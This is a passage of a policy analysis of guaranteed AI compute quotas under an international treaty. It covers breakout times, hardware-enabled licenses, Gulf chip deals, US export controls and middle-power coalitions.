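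| Quota in H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

These times assume that the state uses its whole quota, which means breaking the agreement openly or fooling every inspector. A state that secretly diverted 1,000 of its 10,000 chips would be limited to the speed in the top row.

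A training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would violate the MIRI draft, but developers had already trained dozens of models of that size by 2025. A run of 10^26 FLOP is a better stand-in for a frontier model. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed that level. Neither figure is known to mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous, whereas physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb takes.

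Negotiators can also choose a minimum breakout time and use the formula to calculate the largest quota that preserves it. For the computing alone to take at least a year, a state could have up to about 7,900 H100-equivalents if the forbidden system needs 10^26 FLOP, 790 if it needs 10^25, and 79 if it needs 10^24.

Such limits could leave a country short of compute for ordinary use. The country of 50 million people in the earlier example needed about 12,000 H100-equivalents for everyday requests, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in eight months. If 1 percent of its people also used AI agents heavily, it would need at least 43,000, and the same run would take 67 days. The blog Continuations suggests letting countries outside the United States and China build more gigawatt data centers under a treaty, so that they can serve their own populations. With the mix of chips that OpenAI had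 at the end of 2025, a gigawatt would supply about 900,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete the run in a little over three days.

### What the formula leaves out

A state with 10,000 chips still needs people who know how to train a large model. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. A country with none of them could take control of its data center and then use it poorly. The country would also need training data and working code, as well as new network equipment if the supplier had limited the connections between chips.

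However, a state could do much of this preparation before it openly broke the agreement. Its engineers could practice on lawful training runs, and they could collect data without using many chips. The preparation might then add only a few weeks to the breakout time, even if it had taken years.

Experiments also take compute. Developers test many methods on smaller models before they commit to a large run, and some large runs fail. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. If experiments and failures take three times as much compute as the final run, a state with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 3.2 years instead of 289 days to produce a model with a final run of 10^26 FLOP. It could avoid some of this work by copying published or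 stolen methods.

An inexperienced team would also get less out of each chip. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent utilization for the first stages of training in its comparison of research spending and final training runs at developers such as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips would take 331 days at 35 percent utilization and more than two years at 15 percent. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could cut these times by up to half.

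The state could need far fewer FLOP if it started from an open-weight model. Under the MIRI draft, further training of older models becomes illegal above 10^23 FLOP, which 10,000 chips can perform in seven hours. A run that short would probably end before other governments had agreed on what was happening. The state's gain would depend on how capable the original model was and how much a little more training could improve it.

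### How quickly does breakout time shrink?

Better algorithms shorten breakout time even if the state never receives another chip. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less, including reinforcement learning and other later training. Kaplan adds that some of these models advanced the frontier.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted pseudonymously on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Its example was Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Plan A would make new training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training needs less compute than the plan assumes, smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough to exploit those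 methods.

Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov considers a case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and later methods cut the requirement to a third. Reproducing the model on 10,000 H100-equivalents would then take 289 days, compared with 2.4 years using the original methods.

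Estimates of the usual pace vary. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper also by Ho and colleagues, estimated that it falls to about a sixth. The next table applies both rates to a state that keeps 10,000 H100-equivalents and wants to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

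| Yearly gain in efficiency | Today | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 289 days | 289 days | 289 days |
| Threefold | 289 days | 96 days | 32 days |
| Sixfold | 289 days | 48 days | 8 days |

To keep the computing time needed to match today's model at one year despite sixfold annual efficiency gains, the parties would have to cut the largest safe quota from 7,900 H100-equivalents to about 1,300 after one year and 220 after two, which would hardly guarantee states computing power. If the quota instead grew 2.6-fold a year to keep a constant share of the world's compute, a state that started with 10,000 H100-equivalents would, after one year, be able to match today's model in 19 days.

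Small quotas also offer less protection than the first table suggests. No government would start an eight-year run, but it could wait for better methods. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a state with 1,000 H100-equivalents could wait 18 months and then complete the run in under seven months, about two years from now.

These calculations assume that a model as capable as today's best will be just as dangerous in a year. That makes sense if the supplier fears that someone will build a weapon or lose control of an AI system. If it mainly fears losing its lead, it should compare the quota with next year's frontier. Suppose the leading developers use four times as much compute a year from now, in line with the long-run doubling every six months. Their models would then take 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train with the new methods, and 10,000 chips would need 3.2 years to train an equivalent model.

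### Would algorithms keep improving under an agreement?

The pace of improvement depends on how far the agreement restricts research. The MIRI draft bans work on better training methods, on the expectation that efficiency gains would otherwise eventually make even consumer computers dangerous. Sudden jumps are another concern. Ho and colleagues (2024) credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, which Scher and colleagues equate to about two years of ordinary progress. A breakthrough of that size would cut the run on 10,000 chips from 289 days to 40 with little warning.

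Limiting the size of training runs might itself slow progress. As Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many methods help little in small runs but much more in large ones. Developers' estimates of their progress therefore include some gains that came from using these methods in larger runs.

Davidson thinks this effect is probably small. In one made-up example, a company's new methods appear to be three times as efficient as the previous year's, and the gain is still 2.5-fold after correcting for the larger training run. But Davidson is asking whether AI could rapidly improve itself on fixed hardware, not how a treaty would work. A treaty that held training runs at 10^24 FLOP for a decade would restrict developers much more than a year without growth. A state that then broke the treaty with a run a hundred times larger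 might suddenly get the gains that its methods offer only at that scale, though some of the methods might fail there.

If supplier states keep their own frontier programs, they will keep finding better methods, and some of these will spread. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a country six months behind a leader and assumes that it would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In the model, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Gan derives that share from the assumptions rather than measuring it, but it suggests that a state could benefit from research it had promised not to do.

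Gan also shows that a pause can become less stable even if neither side's AI improves. In the main example, compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret program that starts later has more chips. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. As it shrinks, the parties need more intensive monitoring to discourage cheating. After 18.9 months, deterrence costs more than either side gains from cooperating. If compute doubles every three months, this happens after 10.9 months.

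The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, including the cost of monitoring, so the mechanism is more useful than the dates. A fixed quota would remove one cause of the shrinking catch-up time, at least for a state that couldn't get chips elsewhere. Adding chips every year to preserve the state's share of world compute would bring that cause back.

### What happens if a state leaves?

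A state that can lawfully withdraw may not need to cheat. Finke recommends that an agreement to limit AI require four months' notice of withdrawal. He reasons that if a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and began to build a data center, members would want to be free to resume development before that country caught up. According to Epoch AI data that Finke cites, the fastest frontier data center project so far took about four months to build, and the fastest gigawatt-scale project now planned will take 12.

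Finke's notice period is fairly short. More than two-thirds of the 86 international agreements in a study by Koremenos and Nau require a longer one. Finke accepts a short period partly because governments may change their minds about AI quickly, and a state that feels trapped is more likely to break the rules.

A state with a quota on its own soil has a head start over Finke's newcomer, since it already has chips, a building and electricity. In four months, 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and 100,000 can perform 4 × 10^26. The agreement should therefore keep the training limits and the inspectors in place until the withdrawal notice expires. The supplier could also use those months to buy back the chips, if the departing government agreed.

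The supplier's notice period could be longer than the state's. If the supplier withdrew, a state that had kept its promises might be entitled to two more years of compute, as Estonia is with its data embassy in Luxembourg. If the state withdrew, its entitlement could end after four months. If it also had two years, a government could announce that it was resuming frontier development while its supplier still had to deliver chips.

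A state might also leave the agreement without notice, or a host might seize chips that belong to others. The chips' location determines who could use them the next day.

| Location of the quota | Who could use the chips at once | What a departing state would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The state's own soil | The state | Nothing, if its staff and data are ready |
| A joint data center abroad | The host, including every other member's share | New chips and a building |
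| A hosted reserve | The host | The return of its chips, and a building |

The chips on a state's soil could run for a long time without spare parts or new deliveries. If 5 percent of them failed each year, fewer than 1 in 200 would fail during a 29-day run. The main penalty in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a ban on buying more chips, would therefore take effect far too late to stop a state with a large quota from breaking out.

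A state that left the agreement would lose its access to a joint data center abroad and would have to start again. The host is the greater concern because it could seize the site. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, even if its own share was only 10,000. The other members could demand compensation, but the host might have the model by then.

If the agreement required hosts to return chips, a state whose reserve was hosted abroad could withdraw, collect its 10,000 chips and install them at home to build frontier AI. Luxembourg, for example, must return Estonia's equipment when their agreement ends. If the state built a data center in four months, as the fastest frontier project did, construction and a training run of 10^26 FLOP would together take about 13 months. It would save the construction time if it already had a suitable data center, and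 10,000 H100-equivalents need only about 14 megawatts. To prevent this, the agreement could provide that a departing state is paid for its chips instead of getting them back.

Someone might also steal chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that a standalone processor such as the H100 is small enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal. A supplier could choose bulky equipment for the sites it trusts least, but the state might then have trouble finding software and technicians for it.

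### What would a longer breakout time cost?

The simplest remedy is a smaller quota, but the recipient bears the full burden in lost use. Cutting 12,000 H100-equivalents to 7,900 would extend a training run of 10^26 FLOP from eight months to a year, but it would also leave the country of 50 million with a third less compute than it needs for everyday requests. The loss would be smaller if the supplier also gave the country more efficient models, which could answer more questions on each chip.

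**Spreading the chips across several sites** would not reduce the state's total computing power. If a state divided 10,000 H100-equivalents evenly among ten sites, each site alone would need nearly eight years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The state could link the sites, as Google linked several data centers to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. But training across separate clusters is less efficient, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If linking halved the chips' output, the run would take 19 months.

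Scattering the computers across many sites would hardly affect hospitals, but it would hurt large scientific simulations. It would also require more inspectors and remove the single point at which others could cut the power, so it could make a breakout slower but harder to stop.

**Hosting abroad** takes the chips away from the state that made the promise but gives them to another government. Ten reserves of 10,000 chips in one country would give that host as much breakout capacity as the joint site. Dividing them equally between two hosts would double the time either needs for a run of 10^26 FLOP, to 58 days. A host that already had a million chips would gain relatively little by seizing more. Supplier states may therefore be the safest hosts in this respect, though a state that feared a cutoff would like that arrangement least.

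The American debate about the Gulf shows that suppliers worry about hosts too. CNAS (2025) supports American partnerships to build data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but wants safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in compute. Brookings warns that a host can gain lasting leverage because large clusters are slow and costly to replace. That warning is about American infrastructure, but a small country with its only large cluster abroad would have even less bargaining power.

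**Shared power to switch off the chips** could stop a state from using them to break the agreement, wherever they are located. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers who should sign the operating licenses that secure processors could require. If a chip needs a license from all five governments in a group, any of them can switch it off by refusing to sign, but if one government's license is enough, all five must refuse.

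To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring only one government's signature to keep the chips running. This would suit a state that gives up frontier development, because a dispute with its supplier would not shut down its hospitals as long as another government would sign. But a state that broke the agreement would also need only one government to sign. Requiring three signatures out of five would still protect a state from any two hostile governments, while a violator would need three governments to sign.

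**Short-lived licenses** limit what a state can do after the others refuse to renew. A state running 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilization could perform about 10^25 FLOP with 30 days left on its license, and about 3 × 10^25 with 90 days left. Preventing a run of 10^24 FLOP would require a license of less than three days. With a quota of 100,000 chips, preventing a run of 10^26 FLOP would require a license of less than 29 days.

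A hospital would not want to depend on a new signature every three days. A 90-day license would suit it better and would still rule out the largest run on 10,000 chips. But the parties would have to shorten the license as algorithms improved. If algorithms became six times more efficient in a year, training the equivalent of today's 10^26 FLOP model on those chips would take 48 days, so a 90-day license would no longer prevent it.

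Part of the quota could be exempt from license expiry. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips always allow some basic computation, such as any work on small clusters with slow connections, or inference on models that an authority has irrevocably approved. A hospital could then keep running its approved model after a license lapsed, while larger training jobs stopped. This would protect more of the quota's value than lengthening the license would, without giving the state more time for a forbidden run.

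All licenses depend on hardware that the holder cannot alter. A government with 10,000 chips in its own building could spend years looking for a flaw. If it found a method that worked on every chip, the license period would no longer matter, and other governments might not find out until after it had refused inspection. Chips held abroad would be better protected, because the owner would have to get past both the license and the host's guards. Aarne and Petrie also describe a lock that disables a chip if it is too far from an approved server, which would make stolen or returned chips less useful.

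### Are suppliers the greater risk?

Scher and colleagues address the objection that breakout time is too short under any agreement that leaves AI chips in existence. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they expect that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would stop a violator in time.

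Suppliers own most of the chips that the parties would keep. With a million H100-equivalents, a supplier could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2.9 days, a hundredth of the time a state with 10,000 would need. It would also have experienced researchers, tested code and its own data, so it could prepare quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute and that their frontier laboratories may use half of what the two companies own. In an emergency, the US government could also direct some of the other half to a training run.

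The gap may widen. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or the price of 10,000 H100s about every four hours.

Whether this makes suppliers the greater danger depends on what they have promised. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would also stop large training runs, so either could break the agreement, and their stocks of computing power would matter far more than a small country's quota. Gan finds that the leader's capacity to cheat can end an agreement. If a year of secret full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, and growing compute shortens the time it needs, cooperation lasts 12.4 months instead of 18.9.

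If suppliers keep their frontier programs while other states give theirs up, a supplier can train a larger model without breaking any promise. That model might be more dangerous than anything a forgoing state could build, and reducing quotas would not lessen that danger.

But a supplier's large stock can also discourage others from breaking out. A state with 10,000 chips has little chance of overtaking a supplier with a million, especially if the supplier can restart its own program as soon as it discovers the violation. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that when an agreement relies on verification without locking anyone's chips, the first to cheat gains less of a lead because the other side can respond immediately.

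This works only if the state wants to win a race. It would not deter a government that wanted one dangerous model for its own use, and restarting the supplier's program would not undo the harm if that model escaped control. The number of states with enough compute therefore matters as well as the size of the largest stock. A hundred quotas of 10,000 H100-equivalents add up to one million, the same as one supplier's stock, but they would let each of a hundred governments complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 289 days.

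A supplier that gave a close rival such as China enough chips to match its own would also make an agreement between them harder to keep, unless cheaper monitoring made up for it. In Gan's model, a country six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

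A quota can give a small country the capacity for a large training run while barely slowing the supplier. If a supplier with a million H100-equivalents transferred 10,000 of them, its own training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 42 minutes longer. A recipient that had no chips before could complete a run of that size in 289 days.

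## Would a compute quota be worth accepting?

A quota of 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost a large supplier little, but the recipient has to compare it with what it could get without promising to forgo frontier AI development. Since 2025, the United States has agreed to let Gulf states buy hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and none of the published terms require that promise.

### What has the United States asked for in return for chips?

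In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the campus and operate it with American companies. The two governments reserved its compute for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and for approved cloud providers. They also agreed to tighten checks on customers' identities, and the UAE promised strict measures to prevent diversion of the technology.

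The UAE Embassy expected the first 500 megawatts to start operating in 2026. That much power would run about 450,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the mix of chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But deliveries started slowly. A year after the announcement, the Emirati ambassador confirmed that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived, without saying how many.

Emirati companies were at first allowed to buy only a small part of the 500,000 chips a year that CNAS expected the UAE to import. In November 2025, the United States approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42 and its Saudi counterpart HUMAIN, according to iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026). Even if G42 could have bought all of them, they would have been only 7 percent of the expected annual imports. But since July, the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, have needed no license for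 AI chips, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

The UAE has mainly provided investment and political support in return for this access. It has committed $1.4 trillion to its partnership with the United States. Freifeld reported that when the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement, it cited decades of Emirati help against Iran and its allies, including during the American-Israeli strikes that began in February 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* described the change as a reward for military aid. G42 is also testing a system that tracks every job on its clusters, so that American officials can check who is using the chips.

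Emirati companies remain free to work on frontier AI, and their ambition to do so may even have helped them. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment observed that American efforts to promote AI abroad focused on a few wealthy states that wanted a major role in frontier development, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The United States had mostly overlooked Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and many others.

Qatar's agreement follows the same pattern. The United States will authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. Under the agreement, Qatar must control physical and remote access to the chips and check customers' identities. According to The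 Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026), Qatar had already agreed in 2025 to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States, and it signed a memorandum on critical minerals alongside the AI agreement.

QAI's share alone could support a large training run. If its 100,000 chips were as fast as Nvidia's GB200, they would equal about 240,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. The published conditions on access and customers would not forbid such a run.

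These numbers are maximums, and nobody has guaranteed Qatar any chips. iFynx found no confirmed sale two weeks after the announcement. A compute quota would therefore offer a guarantee that the Gulf deals lack. But a government that can already buy 100,000 chips and keep its frontier program would want much more before giving that program up. Otherwise, the United States would first have to make the existing arrangement less attractive, which would look more like a threat than an inducement.

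### Does alignment with the United States secure a supply?

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to build AI supply chains among trusted partners, from mineral processing to data centers. By September 2026, it had 24 signatories, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes Japan and South Korea as contributing chip manufacturing expertise, Australia minerals, and the UAE and Qatar energy and money.

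In return, signatories get a "concierge" service that helps them buy American AI products. The initiative has ties to the Commerce Department's American AI Export Program, which promotes packages of American hardware and software. Foreign companies appear ineligible to join the groups that sell these packages, so partner countries take part mainly as customers. Neither scheme promises a country any amount of compute.

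Joining Pax Silica may require a state to stay out of competing initiatives. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that tells governments they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Its immediate target seems to be an AI cooperation organization that China launched in July with 29 founding members, but the wording is broad enough to also cover a project among American allies.

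Signing the declaration did not protect Singapore from new export controls. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will divert chips elsewhere (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company in Jakarta can therefore get chips more easily than an Indonesian one.

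The rule also affects whom a foreign data center may serve. Its operator needs a license for new chips if companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries use more than about 760 H100s' worth of its compute. A state that built a data center as a regional business would have to turn away many Chinese customers or risk its supply of new chips. The rule also formally removed most of the Biden administration's 2025 country-by-country limits on chip exports, which the Trump administration had already stopped enforcing.

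In January 2026, the United States loosened one restriction on chip exports to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review license applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. The United States made this change through its own regulation, so it could reverse the change without breaking an agreement.

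In less than two years, the United States has replaced one set of country limits, removed the UAE's license requirement and imposed a new one on Singapore. These shifts make a binding guarantee more attractive. A treaty quota would be harder to change if American law gave it priority over export controls.

### Would the market provide the compute anyway?

Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI's benefits may be unnecessary because markets could spread them anyway. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models such as Llama 2, and prices for using leading models have fallen. But cost was still a barrier when they wrote in January 2025. Moderate use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $18 a month, or 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia.

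Efficient open-weight models have since strengthened the case against giving up frontier AI development in exchange for a quota. By the earlier estimate, a country of 50 million people could serve three ordinary requests per person per day with about 700 H100-equivalents running the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. At Epoch AI's price of $25,000 for an H100, the chips would cost about $17.5 million, which many governments could pay without signing a treaty. If 1 percent of the population also used AI agents heavily, the bill could exceed $200 million, which would make outside help more attractive.

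Chatham House suggests that middle powers could also reduce costs by working with developers such as Google DeepMind or DeepSeek on smaller models, including ones that learn to reproduce the behavior of larger models. These would be cheaper to train and run, and a state that needed fewer chips would be less vulnerable to whoever supplied them.

China is short of chips itself, so it is a more promising source of models than of chips. Anyone can download a Chinese model and run it on American hardware. Brookings notes that these models are near the frontier and cost very little to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

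Open models may not remain so good. Abecassis and colleagues expect that security agencies will press developers to stop releasing their strongest models once the models could help people build weapons. Licenses can also restrict use, as Llama's does by prohibiting most military applications.

The market is also least dependable in a shortage, when a guarantee would be most useful. If a government expects a shortage in one year out of ten, and each shortage would stop its AI services and cost the country $2 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. A completely reliable quota would be worth up to that amount, plus any discount on the chips. If the supplier failed to deliver in one year out of twenty, the quota would reduce the expected loss only to $100 million, and if it failed as often as the market did, the quota would not reduce the loss.

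A state that also bought enough backup chips on the market would lose service only when both sources failed. If the two failures were unrelated, that would happen once in 200 years, and the expected loss would fall to $10 million a year. The failures are probably related, since a supplier has most reason to keep its chips when they are scarce. Even so, the recipient would want a ceiling well above its guaranteed minimum, because it would have to give up its backup if the treaty made the two equal.

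### Can a state rely on its supplier?

Governments often fail to deliver costly help to other countries. Dennis and colleagues point to the UN target for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid, which only five of 31 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development exceeded in 2023. States that were promised compute would have similar reasons to doubt they would receive it. The supplier's own companies would also want the chips, and no international court could easily force the supplier to hand them over.

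The conflict of interest grows with the value of AI. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI's capabilities are most strategically important. A supplier might willingly provide 10,000 chips for hospitals today but resist providing the next batch if a few thousand chips could run a valuable research program. By then, the recipient would have given up its own AI development.

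If the supplier failed to provide the promised computing power, a capable state could resume frontier AI development. This threat gives the supplier a reason to keep its promise, and it is one reason China might want to halt its program without dismantling it. Kenya could not make the same threat. The states that most need an enforceable promise are therefore least able to enforce it themselves. They would need an outside remedy, such as compensation from money the supplier had deposited in advance.

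Dennis and colleagues also describe two ways sharing can become coercive. A powerful state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could provide AI on good terms until another country's economy and public services depended on it, then threaten to cut off access.

The November export rule would make the first of these easy, whether or not that was intended. An Indonesian company that could buy chips without a license in October needed one by the end of November. If the United States then offered Indonesia guaranteed chips for forgoing frontier development, part of the reward would be chips Indonesia had recently been able to buy freely. Indonesia's negotiators could reasonably ask the United States to restore the old access before discussing what Indonesia should receive for restraint.

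Dependence is harder to avoid because a useful quota encourages it. Hospitals that reorganize their work around a model will have trouble going back. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, but a supplier that wanted concessions could suspend service for longer. Local copies of approved models and a long notice period would reduce this risk.

A state that depends on another government for computing power often depends on a company too. In *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (November 2026), Hancock warned that trouble at Nvidia could complicate the region's large bet on its hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned but soon returned, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). A quota in H100-equivalents would let the supplier state switch manufacturers if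 one failed, but the recipient would then have to adapt its software.

Monitoring also has a political drawback. Dennis and colleagues warn that outside supervision of shared compute could undermine the self-determination that many countries hope to gain from it. They compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become more contentious. The UAE accepted close tracking of its chips, but it could also build frontier AI with them. A state that gave up frontier development would face similar supervision with less freedom.

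### What could a poor country use?

About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues, and many more live where digital infrastructure is too weak for wide use of AI. In the estimate that used a larger model, a country of 50 million would need 12,000 H100-equivalents if everyone made ordinary requests. If only 30 percent of its people could get online, it would need about 3,600. The other 8,400, which would cost $210 million at $25,000 each, would sit idle.

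Electricity limits how many chips a country can run at home. If three countries divided a million H100-equivalents in proportion to population, Kenya would receive 163,000. At 1.4 kilowatts each, these would draw about 228 megawatts continuously, as much as a sizable power station produces. Hosting the chips abroad would avoid this problem, but patients and doctors would still need an internet connection to use them.

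A country also needs people who can turn compute into useful services. Someone has to connect a model to hospital records, check its answers in local languages and repair the system when it fails. The supplier could run the services itself, which would require fewer local specialists, but the country would then learn less and depend more on the supplier.

Dennis and colleagues recommend that rich states start by funding digital infrastructure, because it carries little risk and other forms of sharing depend on it. A quota agreement could follow this order by letting a state exchange idle chips for money to build networks and train staff. Its compute would then increase as more people came online. The supplier might also prefer this, because rural mobile networks can't be used to train frontier models.

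The exchange rate should follow the market price of compute rather than what the supplier paid for its chips. The state should also be able to reclaim its full quota later. Otherwise, it would have permanently given up frontier development for a few years of construction money.

### The case for building together instead

Countries with more money and expertise might refuse a quota because they want to build frontier AI themselves. In a November 2025 blueprint that comes partly from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues argue that states without frontier AI become dependent if they adopt American or Chinese systems, because the owners can copy their data, withhold the best capabilities or cut off service. They add that states that avoid those systems may fall behind economically and militarily.

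A compute quota would mostly lead to the first of these outcomes. The state would have chips but would still need others to develop its best models. Abecassis and colleagues accept that a multinational project could begin with rented compute, but they want it to use foreign-owned machines as little as possible because renting creates vulnerabilities. A reserve in a supplier's data center would have the same vulnerabilities.

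The blueprint compares four ways to get advanced AI. Imported closed models are only a few months behind the frontier, but their owners can deny access. Open models cost little and usually lag by more than six months. National champions give countries some control, but each country has to pay for its own infrastructure, and the separate efforts fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that only a multinational partnership could be competitive and affordable while protecting its members' sovereignty.

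The partnership would combine compute, data and researchers from what the blueprint calls "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. These 87 include people who left home for American companies, so they are potential recruits rather than researchers the project already has.

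Identified clusters in the G7 outside the United States have computing power equivalent to 79,000 H100s. If they worked as one machine at 40 percent utilization, they could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 37 days. But the clusters are far apart and busy with other work.

Staying at the frontier would be harder. Europe's gigafactory tender aims to raise about €30 billion, or $35 billion, for as many as seven sites, according to Brookings. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading cluster in 2028 would cost $20.6 billion, so the entire program would pay for fewer than two clusters of that kind. The program is also late, since the blueprint relied on having five gigafactories by 2027 and the first are now due to open around mid-2028.

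Brookings proposes a more modest coalition of Europe, Japan, South Korea and others, which it doesn't expect to match the United States or China. The coalition would concentrate on AI for robots, factories, hospitals, power grids and other systems where buyers care who controls the technology. Members would share large training runs, compute and test facilities, then build their own products on top. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) similarly argues that middle powers gain more by combining complementary strengths than by pursuing an independence they cannot achieve.

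Government purchases could hold this coalition together better than subsidies. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, while the gigafactory tender offers only €10 billion of public money. If governments committed part of their existing purchases to coalition products, companies could borrow against the promised revenue. Brookings credits early orders with helping Airbus succeed. It contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards without anyone being responsible for a product.

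The coalition would still rely on the United States for compute. Noetra, a Japanese project that Brookings considers a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Washington could restrict exports of those chips if it disliked the coalition. However, the American industry depends on European lithography machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold these goods, but their importance gives both sides a reason for restraint.

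Accepting a quota would end the Oxford project, whose purpose is frontier development, but much of the Brookings program could continue if the agreement allowed large training runs for robotics and other specialized systems. Japan might then accept guaranteed chips for Noetra and give up only general-purpose frontier models, which Brookings does not expect the coalition to build at American scale.

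A separate offer to one member of a joint project could still damage the others. If South Korea took a quota and left, the remaining members would lose its money, its engineers and its influence over memory supply. A supplier that feared a new competitor might therefore offer one important member more than that country's own program was worth. The members could protect themselves by agreeing to negotiate together.

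### Whose restraint would a supplier pay for?

A supplier has the clearest reason to offer a compute quota to states that could build frontier AI alone or with partners. South Korea, for example, produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to South Korean science ministry figures cited by Brookings. The UAE has fewer researchers but can buy chips and hire more people. Both would want a lot in return. South Korea would lose the chance to help found a third center of frontier AI, and the UAE would give up a program that the United States already lets it equip.

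Compute alone may not persuade these states to forgo frontier development, because they can already get much of it. They might also insist on access to the supplier's best models, a say in how the supplier develops them, or a limit on the supplier's own program. If they accepted a quota without any of these, they would stay permanently behind in exchange for more dependable access to compute they can already buy.

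A country with no chips, few specialists and little money would give up almost nothing today by agreeing not to develop frontier AI. Even a modest quota could therefore be worth accepting, provided the country could use the compute and leave the agreement later. But the supplier may see no reason to offer one, since the country probably wouldn't develop frontier AI anyway.

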